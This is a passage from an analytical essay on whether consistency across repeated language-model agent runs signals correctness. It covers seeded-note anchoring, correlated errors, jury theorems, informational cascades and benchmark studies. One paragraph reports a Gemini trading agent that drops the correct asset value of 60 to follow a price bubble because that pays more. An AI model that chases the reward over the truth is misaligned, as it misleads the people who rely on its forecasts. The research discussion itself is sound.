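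Xie acknowledges that if the notes contain a narrow definition, such as a total of about 270, both agents may adopt it without checking. Xie considers calibration more likely because 266 falls within Opus's range, but concedes that "we cannot fully rule out anchoring". Since Opus's notes were the seed, falling within its range is little evidence against anchoring. Xie is also more careful in listing what the experiment demonstrated than in the conclusion. The list includes faster convergence, higher coverage and the transfer of knowledge to a weaker model, but not better judgement by the Evaluator.

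Xie's project page presents anchoring as a benefit: "Knowledge anchors not just what agents collect, but how they evaluate." Anchoring helps if the definition is sound, because it stops agents from inventing a new one in each run, but it does harm if the definition leaves out cards the user wanted.

As a safeguard, Forage has the Evaluator answer questions from round two onwards, which can help if it is about to settle too early. But when several notes give the figure 266, the Evaluator can easily answer that the denominator is accurate, and run 006's explanation reads like an answer of this kind. A question that required evidence from outside the notes would be harder to answer this way.

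The Evaluator also remembers its estimates from earlier rounds, so it can check whether they are still changing. This check works best when the Evaluator makes the first estimate independently. An estimate that starts near an inherited total and stays there will look settled even if nobody has tested it.

Extra rounds give the Planner more time to find cards that the Evaluator did not expect. But the notes made the runs cheaper partly by shortening them, so the Evaluator had fewer chances to question what it had inherited.

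For a later version, Xie suggests labelling notes by confidence and adding some that encourage agents to try a different source. Xie also imagines a manager that would restart a run with different notes when the current ones seem to be anchoring it. The manager couldn't recognise anchoring from a total that stays the same from run to run, but it could do so by changing the total in the notes and leaving the rules alone.

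### Cost, rounds and cleaner records

The savings in cost and rounds are better supported than the claim about evaluation. One seeded run cost $9.85, but the other five averaged about $4.19, well below the $6.36 of the cheapest cold run. These figures don't depend on whether 266 is the right total.

Anchoring could still explain part of the saving, because an Evaluator that accepts 266 early can stop early. The user still pays less, but may get less checking. Lost connections also made some cold runs longer. Xie reports similar errors in the seeded runs, which recovered faster because they started from a ready-made list, which made them less vulnerable to one failed round. This is an advantage of the method, but its size depends on how often connections fail. If the six seeded runs were a single sequence, another sequence might save more or less.

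The improvement in the records is the easiest to check because it needs no denominator. Anyone who opens the files can see repeated cards, or dates in the product-name column. Much of this improvement came from a note that recommends starting from a ready-made list. The note also includes the fact that Opus collected 299 records that way. The last three seeded runs used the method but settled on 266, so they could follow the note's advice without copying its number.

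## How much agreement proves when runs share a source

The bias of an estimate is the gap between its average over many runs and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of single runs from that average. Together they make up the mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

One run's error is X − T = (X − μ) + (μ − T), where X is the run's answer, μ is the average answer and T is the true value. The squared error is therefore (X − μ)² + (μ − T)² + 2(X − μ)(μ − T). Over many runs, the first term averages to the variance, and the second is the squared bias. The third averages to zero because the distances above and below μ cancel.

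A hypothetical catalogue contains 300 products under an agreed counting rule. Three seeded runs all report 266, so each run and their average are wrong by 34. Six cold runs have no bias and a standard deviation of 30, so a single run is typically wrong by about 30. Their errors partly cancel, and the average of the six has a standard deviation of 30 ÷ √6, or about 12. The cold runs' average is therefore typically closer to the true total, even though the runs disagree. A user who doesn't know that total can't tell which average is closer, because they can estimate the variance from the reports but not the bias.

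The assumption of zero bias favors cold runs. The cold runs in Forage probably all left duplicates in, and averaging doesn't remove an error that every run makes.

### Traders who make the same mistake

A simulated asset market shows the difference between shared and individual errors. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had six language-model agents predict the price of an asset over 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and a bank account pays 5% interest, so the asset is worth 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. The agents' own predictions set its price:

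price = (average prediction for the next period + 3) ÷ 1.05

If all six agents predict 60, the price is 60. If they predict more, the price rises, which makes the higher predictions look sensible. Each agent sees past prices and its own predictions but not the other agents' predictions, and it earns more the closer its prediction is to the price.

Saxena and colleagues split the agents' mean squared error into a common error and a dispersion error. The common error is the squared distance between the average prediction and the price, and the dispersion error is the average squared distance of each prediction from the average prediction. In a hypothetical period, the price is 400, four agents predict 450, one predicts 440 and one predicts 460. The average prediction is 450, so the common error is 50² = 2,500. The dispersion error is (10² + 10²) ÷ 6, or about 33, so nearly all the error is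 shared.

The experiment tested 15 models, each in markets of six copies. Five of them formed price bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. In four of those five, the common error was larger than the dispersion error, meaning the copies shared most of their error. One of the five, Qwen3-14B, produced a bubble in all 20 repeats of its market, so anyone who took that consistency for accuracy would have been badly misled. Copies of Gemini-3-Flash agreed even more closely, but they were right, with every agent predicting exactly 60 throughout. When asked directly, that model identified the published experiment behind the simulation, though it could also have derived 60 from its instructions.

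Mixing models did not make the errors independent. In a market of six different models, a bubble formed in 26 of 50 runs, although only two of the six models formed bubbles in markets made up of their own copies. The error the agents shared still made up 41% of the total error. These agents never communicated, but they all saw the same prices. In another set of markets, Gemini-3-Flash first predicted the correct value, 60, alongside five Qwen3-14B agents, but then followed the trend because predicting 60 earned it little.

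These figures measure error against the market price, although an appendix describes the common error as a deviation from the asset's fundamental value. Measuring against the price can make a shared mistake look small. If all six agents predicted 900 in every period, the price would be 903 ÷ 1.05 = 860. Their predictions would miss the price by 40 but the fundamental value of 60 by 840.

### How many runs a group is worth

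Averaging helps only as far as the runs' errors differ. Suppose that n runs each have variance σ² and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

because the sum of the answers contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², and averaging divides the total by n². The average of k independent runs has variance σ² ÷ k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of runs:

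k = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Six hypothetical runs with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent runs. Adding more runs hardly helps, because at that correlation the equivalent number of independent runs can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.9, which is also about 1.1.

Measuring this correlation requires many questions with known answers, because an error shared by all the answers to one question looks the same as no error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, used 529 questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models and measured each error in powers of ten. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes 30 answers about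 as informative as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. Without the shared error on each question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%.

The first answers in this experiment were independent in that no agent had seen another's. On any given question, they scattered around the model's average answer as independent draws should, but that average was usually wrong. The models were fairly small, had no search tools, and ran with extended reasoning switched off. Copies of an agent that can look things up may share less error, or more if they all find the same faulty page.

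Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that letting agents see each other's answers made them agree more without making them more accurate. When agents in groups of five saw each other's answers and revised their own twice, the typical spread fell by 93%, but the shared error changed by less than 1%. In a second experiment, agents that revised alone ended up further apart than they had started, yet improved about as much as those that saw their peers' answers.

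Using models from different companies makes agreement somewhat stronger evidence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, an accuracy of 90.9%. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, but people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the 29 answers counted as wrong may be defensible.

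### What independence means in the jury theorem

The case for trusting a majority goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors vote independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the majority is more likely to be right the larger the jury is, and its accuracy approaches certainty. When each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a jury of three and about 98% of the time in a jury of 101.

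Independence here means that once the true answer is fixed, one juror's vote gives no information about another's. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) point out in *Independent Opinions?* that people who form their opinions in complete isolation can still have dependent opinions, for example because they all see the same evidence. Two runs that never communicate are likewise dependent if both rely on the same wrong web page.

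Courtroom juries have the same problem, since every juror hears the same evidence. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the theorem requires the truth itself to be the last influence that all the votes share. In a trial, that influence is usually the evidence. Suppose that a set of notes supports the right answer on 80% of tasks, and that each run independently interprets the notes correctly 90% of the time. As the number of runs grows, the correct readings almost always outvote the misreadings, so the majority gives the answer the notes support. That answer is right on only about 80% of tasks, however many runs are added.

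Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that a large group can reach the right answer even if its members' votes are somewhat correlated. This requires a suitable voting rule and an average covariance between voters that becomes small as the group grows. For seeded agents, this is a reason to start several separate sequences of notes rather than extend one. A hypothetical sequence of 30 runs with a correlation of 0.9 is worth 1.1 independent runs. If the same 30 runs were split into six sequences of five, with the same correlation within each sequence and none between them, they would be worth about 6.5. The real figure would be lower because all six sequences would use the same model, but they would cost no more to run than one long sequence.

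### The weight of a copied answer

Bayes' rule determines how much a matching answer should change someone's confidence in a claim. The odds that the claim is true after the evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a run reports 266 with probability 0.3 when 266 is the right total, since even a good search often misses a few items. When 266 is wrong, a run reports it with probability 0.02, because wrong totals scatter over many numbers. One report of 266 has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 ÷ 0.02 = 15. The ratios multiply for independent reports, so three matching reports favour 266 by 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 to 1.

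Now suppose that the second and third runs can read the first run's total. Each copies it with probability 0.9 and otherwise does its own count. If the first run reported 266, the chance that the second does too is

- 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93 if 266 is right
- 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.902 if 266 is wrong

The likelihood ratio for the second and third reports is therefore 0.93 ÷ 0.902, or about 1.03 each. Together, the three reports favour 266 by 15 × 1.03 × 1.03, or about 16 to 1, compared with 15 to 1 for the first report alone.

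Whether 16 to 1 is strong enough evidence depends on how likely a total of 266 was beforehand. If the chance was 2%, three independent reports of 266 would raise it to almost 99%, while one report and two probable copies would raise it to about 25%. If all three runs could read 266 in their notes, their reports favour that total by only about 1.1 to 1, in addition to any evidence the notes gave for it.

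A seeded run that disagrees with its notes is as strong evidence as a cold run that disagrees, because in this example only a run that did its own count can disagree. The seeded run reports a total other than 266 with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 if 266 is right and 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 if it is wrong. The ratio is 0.71, the same as for a cold run (0.7 ÷ 0.98). The one protein run in Forage that disagreed with the earlier total may therefore be stronger evidence than another match would have been.

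The result for independent runs depends heavily on the 0.02 chance of a false 266. If the model has a habit that leads it to the same wrong total, that chance might be 0.2. Each report then has a ratio of 1.5, and three independent matches favour 266 by only 3.4 to 1. A match between cold runs is therefore strong evidence only if the runs vary somewhat in their methods or sources.

### How a sequence settles on one answer

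Copying can be sensible for each run and still leave the sequence with a poor answer. Two papers from 1992 explain how this happens among people. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. They choose in turn, after seeing the earlier choices. Suppose that 99 of the tips favour B, but the first person to choose has the one tip that favours A.

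The first person picks A. The second infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels out their own tip for B. That leaves the initial 51% in favor of A, so they pick A too. The second would have picked A whatever their tip was, so the third learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the second. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined tips make it almost certain that B is better.

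*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes an informational cascade, which begins when a person's best move is to follow earlier choices whatever their own information suggests. Later choices then reveal nothing new, so a thousand followers add no evidence to the choices of the first few people. In the paper's main example, people decide in turn whether to adopt something, and each has a private signal. If the signals are right 75% of the time, a sequence of 1,000 people settles on the correct choice 81% of the time, only slightly more often than one person acting alone. A majority vote of 1,000 people who each followed their own signal would almost never be wrong.

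A cascade is easy to break because it rests on little evidence. A single piece of public evidence, even one weaker than a private signal, can make people use their own information again. If such evidence appears about ten times over the 1,000 decisions, the sequence settles on the correct choice 98% of the time. For a catalogue, a partial list from an outside source could serve as this evidence. Seeing what earlier people knew, as well as what they chose, also helps. When Bikhchandani and colleagues let people see earlier signals, each new signal joined the common evidence even if its owner followed the crowd, and enough contrary signals eventually changed the decision. Later runs get this kind of evidence from a note that lists sources and doubtful cases, but not from one that records only a total.

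Banerjee shows that a large group may do better if the first few people can't see each other's choices. Their choices then carry independent information, which everyone after them can use. An experimenter could likewise start several runs without notes, compare their results and only then write notes for the rest.

Cascades don't arise when a choice reveals all the information behind it. In Banerjee's example, people take turns estimating an unknown average, each combining a private measurement with the earlier estimates. If the first person reports 266 and the second makes an equally good measurement of 290, the second reports 278. The third can work out the 290 from those two reports, so no information is lost and the estimates approach the truth. Agents that report totals could in principle do the same, but if they blended their own counts with earlier ones, they would rarely produce exactly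 the same number several times. The three runs that ended at 266 look more like yes-or-no decisions about whether to accept an existing total, and a "yes" reveals little about what the run would have counted by itself.

Economists have raised a similar objection to herding in financial markets, where investors can choose how much to invest and so reveal more than a yes or no. In *On the Robustness of Herds*, Chari and Kehoe (2002) reply that herds still form if the model doesn't fix the order in which investors act. Their argument is hard to apply to agents that run one after another on someone else's schedule.

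Both 1992 models also give people private information without their having to search for it. An agent has to spend time and money searching, and a run that relies on its notes may never do so. Its records would then show no contrary evidence, because it never had any to suppress.

### When the shared source is right

If the notes are correct, a run does best by following them. Suppose cold runs are independent and each is right 60% of the time, so a majority of three is right 65% of the time. If three seeded runs all follow notes that are right 90% of the time, they always agree, and their shared answer is right 90% of the time. Their agreement adds no evidence that the notes are correct, but a user who wants a correct answer is still better off with the seeded runs.

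Averages work the same way. The average of six unbiased cold runs with a standard deviation of 30 is typically wrong by about 12. Suppose good notes reduce the standard deviation to 10 and raise the correlation to 0.9, without adding any bias. The six seeded runs then count as only 1.1 independent ones, but their average is typically wrong by about 10. The effective number of runs measures how much repetition helps, and a group with a low number can still be more accurate than one with a high number.

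*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. Information that makes every voter more competent also tends to make their votes more alike. People who seed agents with prior knowledge deliberately give up some independence between runs to make each run more competent. The resulting correlation makes agreement weaker evidence for an answer, but it doesn't make the answer wrong.

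### Estimating what both searches missed

Even notes without a single error can distort an estimate of how much is still missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later catching a second batch. The same method can estimate how many items exist when two runs have searched for them. Let N be the unknown total, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of items that the two runs found, and m the number that both found. If the searches are independent and every item is equally easy to find, the second run should find the same share of the first run's items as of all items:

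m ÷ n₁ = n₂ ÷ N, and therefore N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate uses the overlap between two runs' findings to estimate how much both have missed. The estimate rises as the overlap shrinks, so a large overlap suggests that the runs have found nearly everything.

In a hypothetical catalogue of 350 items, two independent runs each find 250. The second run is expected to find about 71% (250 ÷ 350) of the items on the first run's list, an overlap of about 179. The formula then gives 250 × 250 ÷ 179, or about 350, which is the correct total.

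Now suppose both runs start from notes that list the same 230 items, all of them real, and each adds 20 of the remaining 120 by its own search. The expected overlap among the additions is 20 × 20 ÷ 120, or about 3, which brings the total overlap to about 233. The estimate becomes 250 × 250 ÷ 233, or about 268. Together the runs have found about 267 different items, so the search looks almost finished when about 83 items are still missing.

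Anyone who has the notes can fix this by applying the formula only to the items each run added. With the unrounded overlap of 3.33, the formula gives 20 × 20 ÷ 3.33 = 120 items outside the notes, or 350 in all. This corrected estimate is shaky because it depends on a handful of matches. With two matches the total would be 430, and with five it would be 310. When runs start from long notes, their overlap is informative only if they add many items of their own.

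Cold runs also usually give an estimate that is too low, because some items are easier to find than others. Suppose 200 of the 350 items are prominent, and each run finds 95% of them but only 40% of the other 150. Each run still returns 250 items, but the expected overlap rises to about 205 and the estimate falls to about 306.

Both runs also have to count items by the same rule. If they record 20 of the 179 shared items differently, perhaps because one lists a graphics card by name and the other by memory version, a simple comparison finds only 159 matches. The estimate then rises to about 393, even though neither run missed any more items.

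## How well consistency tracks correctness when answers are known

Xie's graphics-card catalogue has no answer key. For questions that do have one, researchers can run a model several times on each question, score every run, and measure how often runs that agree are right. The runs in the experiments below started without notes, so any agreement came from the model and the task.

### Consistent runs are right more often

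Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested four models on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from two passages. The agent could search for passages, open one or submit an answer. Each model attempted each question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs, and Mehta counted the distinct sequences of actions in each set of ten runs.

| Model | Correct when runs used one or two sequences | Correct when runs used four or more |
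|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% |

Every model was more accurate on questions where its runs took the same steps. Part of this gap is due to difficulty, because most runs on an easy question go straight to the right passage, so they are both similar and correct. To allow for this, Mehta rated each question by how often all four models answered it correctly, then compared questions of similar difficulty with consistent and inconsistent runs. Among the 132 easy questions, the gap shrank to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5. It disappeared for Claude, which got over 90% of the easy questions right whether or not its runs were consistent.

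With difficulty held constant, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. A correlation of −0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the remaining variation in accuracy, so for three of the four models, consistency does little to help predict accuracy once someone knows how hard a question is. A user who doesn't know that can still use consistency as a clue to the question's difficulty. The control for difficulty is imperfect because each model's own results make up a quarter of the difficulty rating.

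On the 36 hardest questions, consistency was a much less reliable sign of correctness. In 61 cases, a model took consistent steps on one of these questions, and 52 of those answers were marked wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct but written in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", which leaves about 36 wrong answers out of 61. Under more lenient scoring, consistent answers scored 9 to 16 points higher than inconsistent ones, but most were still wrong.

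In a smaller test, lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, made three models more consistent but no more accurate. Each model answered 20 questions five times. When the temperature went from 0.7 to 0, Claude's average number of different sequences of steps per question fell from 1.7 to 1.0, so all its runs on a question took the same steps. Its accuracy stayed at 85%. Gemini went from 2.2 sequences to 1.0 and stayed at 75% accuracy, and Llama went from 3.3 to 2.3 and stayed at 82%. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an older model that Mehta tested separately, rose nine points at temperature 0.

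When runs agree without notes or a lowered temperature, their agreement is a sign that the question was easy for the model. Lowering the temperature removes disagreement without making the question easier, and seeding runs with notes could do the same.

Yagubyan found a similar link between consistency and success in 1,140 runs of six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Runs counted as more consistent when fewer changes were needed to turn one run's list of tool calls into another's. When the runs used nearly the same tools in the same order, 90.2% were correct, compared with 61.2% when the order varied more. Differences in the details, such as search terms or the wording of a message, were not significantly related to success.

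Some of this link comes from the scoring. A run fails if it skips a required tool, and when only some runs skip it, the runs' tool sequences also become less alike. The result still helps in choosing what to compare. Two agents can word a search differently without harm, but if one never searches, something has probably gone wrong.

Consistency was lowest on requests that left the agent to decide what to do, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". The average similarity of the details was 0.52 on these requests and 0.72 on the others. Yagubyan concludes that clearer instructions would improve consistency more than changing the model would. A catalogue request is more like these requests than the others, so low consistency on it is weak evidence of error.

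### Voting, or answering only when runs agree

A user with several answers can take the most common one, a method known as self-consistency, or accept an answer only when all the runs agree. Mehta compared the two using groups of three runs:

| Model | One run | Majority of three | Only when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 54% |
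| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 65% |

Voting raised accuracy by at most two points, while requiring agreement raised it by between 6 and 14 points for three of the models. The gain from requiring agreement comes entirely from leaving questions out. Llama declined 46% of the questions, and a majority of its three runs would have been right on about 62% of those. Declining is a good choice if a wrong answer would cause serious problems and a person can take over, but it doesn't help someone who needs an answer to every question.

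Voting helps only on questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time overall. If it has a 75% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote of three runs is right 84% of the time. But if it always gets the same 75% of questions right and the rest wrong, the majority is right 75% of the time, the same as a single run.

Agents seem to be closer to the second case. Even with ten runs, voting added only 4.4 points for Llama, 2.0 for Claude and 0.9 for GPT-5, and Gemini lost half a point. Mehta quotes gains of 5 to 17 points for voting on arithmetic and common-sense questions that a model answers in one response, and attributes the difference to the way agents work. If an agent's first search is for the wrong person, everything it reads afterwards is about that person, and other runs may well start with the same search.

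Agreement between runs is also a better warning of a wrong answer than the model's stated confidence. On 100 of the questions, Mehta asked three models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each run. Each measure's score is how often it rated a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, and guessing would score 50%. Stated confidence scored between 48% and 55%, and agreement between 65% and 74%.

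Gemini is the exception among the four models. All three of its runs agreed on 65% of the questions, but they were wrong on more than a quarter of those. Mehta attributes this to Gemini making consistent errors often, relative to how often its inconsistent runs reached the right answer by luck. The published figures don't fit that explanation. Gemini took consistent steps to a wrong answer on 9% of the questions, the same as GPT-5, and inconsistent steps to a right one on 14%, almost twice as many as GPT-5. More likely, Gemini's runs often reached the same wrong answer by different routes. Its runs took varied steps and had a wrong majority answer on 19% of the questions, the highest share of any model.

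Xie's three matching runs also reached 266 by different steps, but Gemini's results suggest that a shared answer is little more likely to be correct when the steps differ.

A check for agreement can miss errors that a model makes consistently. The majority of Claude's ten runs was wrong on 16.5% of the questions, and its runs took consistent steps to a wrong answer on 10%, so 61% of its errors were consistent. Llama's majority was wrong on 22% and its runs were consistently wrong on 5.5%, so 25% of its errors were consistent. Claude's share is higher mainly because its runs are consistent far more often, on 77.5% of the questions compared with 30.5% for Llama. By the second step, Llama's runs had diverged on half the questions and Claude's on about one in twenty.

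A consistent answer from Claude is therefore slightly more likely to be right than one from Llama (86% versus 82%). But when Claude is wrong, its runs are less likely to disagree than Llama's, so users are warned of an error less often.

### Five attempts at the same wrong repair

Programming tasks allow a stricter check because a project's own tests show whether a repair works. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta gave four models 50 real bug reports from five Python projects and ran each model five times per report.

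| Model | Runs that submitted a repair | Runs whose repair passed | Tasks with five submissions and no pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

GPT-5 submitted a repair every time, yet on 19 of the 50 tasks none of its five repairs passed. Those tasks account for 68% of its failed runs. For most tasks and models, either all five runs passed or none did, and voting among the runs can't help in those cases.

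One of the bugs was in Astropy, a toolkit for astronomers. When a user added a certain kind of array to a table, the program silently converted it to another type. The correct fix was to remove the four lines that did the conversion. Claude misinterpreted the task in all five runs. It kept the conversion and added a warning that this behavior would change in future, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 made the same mistake in seven steps.

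Different models also fail repeatedly on some of the same tasks. On seven tasks, at least three of the four models each submitted five repairs that all failed, and on eight tasks, no model succeeded in any run. Agreement between models would have been misleading on many of these tasks.

Mehta argues that the wrong repairs for a task are nearly identical. GPT-5's wrong repairs for the same task had an average text similarity of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for repairs from different tasks. This is weak evidence, because two repairs for the same bug will usually edit the same file whether they are right or wrong. Across all 50 tasks, GPT-5's repairs had an average similarity of 0.29. If the 0.27 and 0.29 figures use the same measure, its failed repairs were no more alike than its repairs in general.

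The similarity of the repairs was also a poor guide to which model was best. Claude passed most often, and on 27 tasks all five of its repairs worked, but its repairs were the least alike, at 0.13, although the paper's text calls them the most consistent. A bug can have several good repairs, so repairs that are written differently may still agree on what the program should do. Claude was the most consistent of the four models by another measure, the variation in the number of steps, so any claim that consistency predicts success needs to specify what was consistent.

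Pass rates barely changed when Mehta told the models to state their understanding of the bug before editing any code. Claude's went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. Telling GPT-5 to write a failing test first also made little difference to its pass rate, which went from 44.4% to 44.0%, although the number of tasks on which it submitted five failed repairs fell from 19 to 16. A model that misreads a bug report can state its misreading clearly and then write a test for it. This is a reason to be cautious about Forage's fixed questions, which also ask an agent to review its own interpretation.

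A false premise in the instructions can make runs agree too. For ten of the tasks, Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started but still gave the agent the original bug report. The right response was to change nothing, but every model edited the correct code in at least 60% of its runs.

Disagreement between runs is useful where a trustworthy test exists, because choosing among repairs can only help if they differ. If the test suite could be used to pick the best of three repairs, GPT-5's success rate would rise from 44% to 58% and Claude's from 65% to 74%.

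### How much of the error is consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error repeats from run to run (bias) and how much changes (variance), usually with at least 30 samples per question. They define a model's error-incoherence as

variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

A value of 0 means that every error is consistent, and a value of 1 means that the errors are entirely random. A model with a low error rate can still have a high value if its errors are random.

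The share of variance grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Hard questions take longer, which could explain the trend, so Hägele and colleagues also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had a clearly higher share of variance but about the same accuracy.

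If this holds for open-ended tasks, agreement between long cold runs should be good evidence of correctness, because wrong runs would mostly give different answers. The result seems to conflict with the coding agents that failed in the same way five times. The findings differ partly because Mehta recorded only whether a repair passed the whole test suite, while Hägele and colleagues recorded which individual tests it passed.

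Suppose a task has three tests, and each of three runs fails a different one:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Whole suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Run B | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Run C | pass | pass | fail | fail |

All three runs failed the suite as a whole, so at that level they were consistent. On individual tests, the average score is 2/3 instead of 1, which gives a squared bias of 1/9 and a variance of 2/9, so variance makes up two thirds of the error. How consistent the runs look depends on how finely we compare them, just as runs with matching totals can have different catalogues.

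For the multiple-choice questions in this experiment, each sample came with a different random set of worked examples, so the variance came from differences in the examples as well as from repeated sampling. Runs that all received the same examples would probably have agreed more.

Hägele and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities o4-mini gave to each option reduced variance but not bias. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, so averages of 32 answers had 1/32 of the variance of single answers.

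Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but they were not uniformly more consistent. The share of error due to variance fell on easy questions and stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. On hard questions, the larger models had learned to avoid consistent mistakes faster than random ones. These models were from 2025 and had up to 32 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to the strongest current models.

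### Repeating, rewording and applying

Low spread is reasonable but inconclusive evidence of understanding. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so an agent's runs should agree when it understands the question and scatter when it doesn't. The HotpotQA results fit this pattern on average. But an agent that has memorised an answer, or misreads the question in the same way each time, will also give consistent answers. Harder tests can separate these cases, whereas repeating the identical question produces agreement in all of them.

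One such test is to change the question slightly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers every version correctly on every repeated try.

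Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but passed an average of only 85.8% of the families. They could do the tasks, since each of the five succeeded on every family when one success in four tries was enough. For the weakest of the 18, the gap between these two family scores was 80 points. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the questions are not typical easy ones.

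The errors were still far from random. Judging by its name, the family pass⁴ measure appears to involve four tries at each of the four versions, or 16 answers. If its errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families. The actual figure was 85.8%, so the errors were concentrated in certain families, where a model was less reliable. Most of the wrong answers, 73%, came from misreading pictures. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 31% involved a position, direction or path and 23% a miscount of objects.

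A model's overall accuracy can stay steady while its individual answers change. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports results for a model called Jev on multiple-choice questions presented in eight ways. On 731 questions with ten options each, Jev lost between 28% and 30% of its initially correct answers in at least one of the other presentations, but its accuracy varied by only about two points. On the hard questions, it lost about half of its initially correct answers. Two presentations could therefore have almost the same score but different sets of correct answers, which someone who saw only the scores would miss.

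Rewording a question shows whether the answer depends on details that shouldn't matter, but a model with a firm misconception can pass this test too. A further test is to ask the model to use the same idea somewhere else. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) start from why short exams work for people. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can expose the mistake. If a model can misunderstand an idea in ways that no person would, it may pass those questions without understanding it. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

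Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, models still failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They also misjudged about 27% of the examples they were shown, on yes-or-no questions where guessing would get half wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, which it recognised when asked.

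Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether each model's answers were consistent with each other. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model to classify what it had written. GPT-4o's classification contradicted its earlier answer about 32% of the time, and o3-mini's did so less than 2% of the time.

But o3-mini, which was almost perfectly consistent on one test, did much worse on a broader one. It had to write new questions about a concept, answer them correctly or slightly incorrectly as instructed, and then grade the answers. About a third of its grades didn't match what it had been asked to write. Some of these mismatches may have occurred only because it is hard to write a slightly wrong answer on purpose.

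The main weakness of the paper by Mancoridis and colleagues is that they didn't give people the tests they gave the models. They give examples of errors that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but a psychology student who can define the sunk cost fallacy might also disagree with experts about whether a Reddit post shows it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates are probably out of date, but the distinction between stating a rule and using it doesn't depend on those rates.

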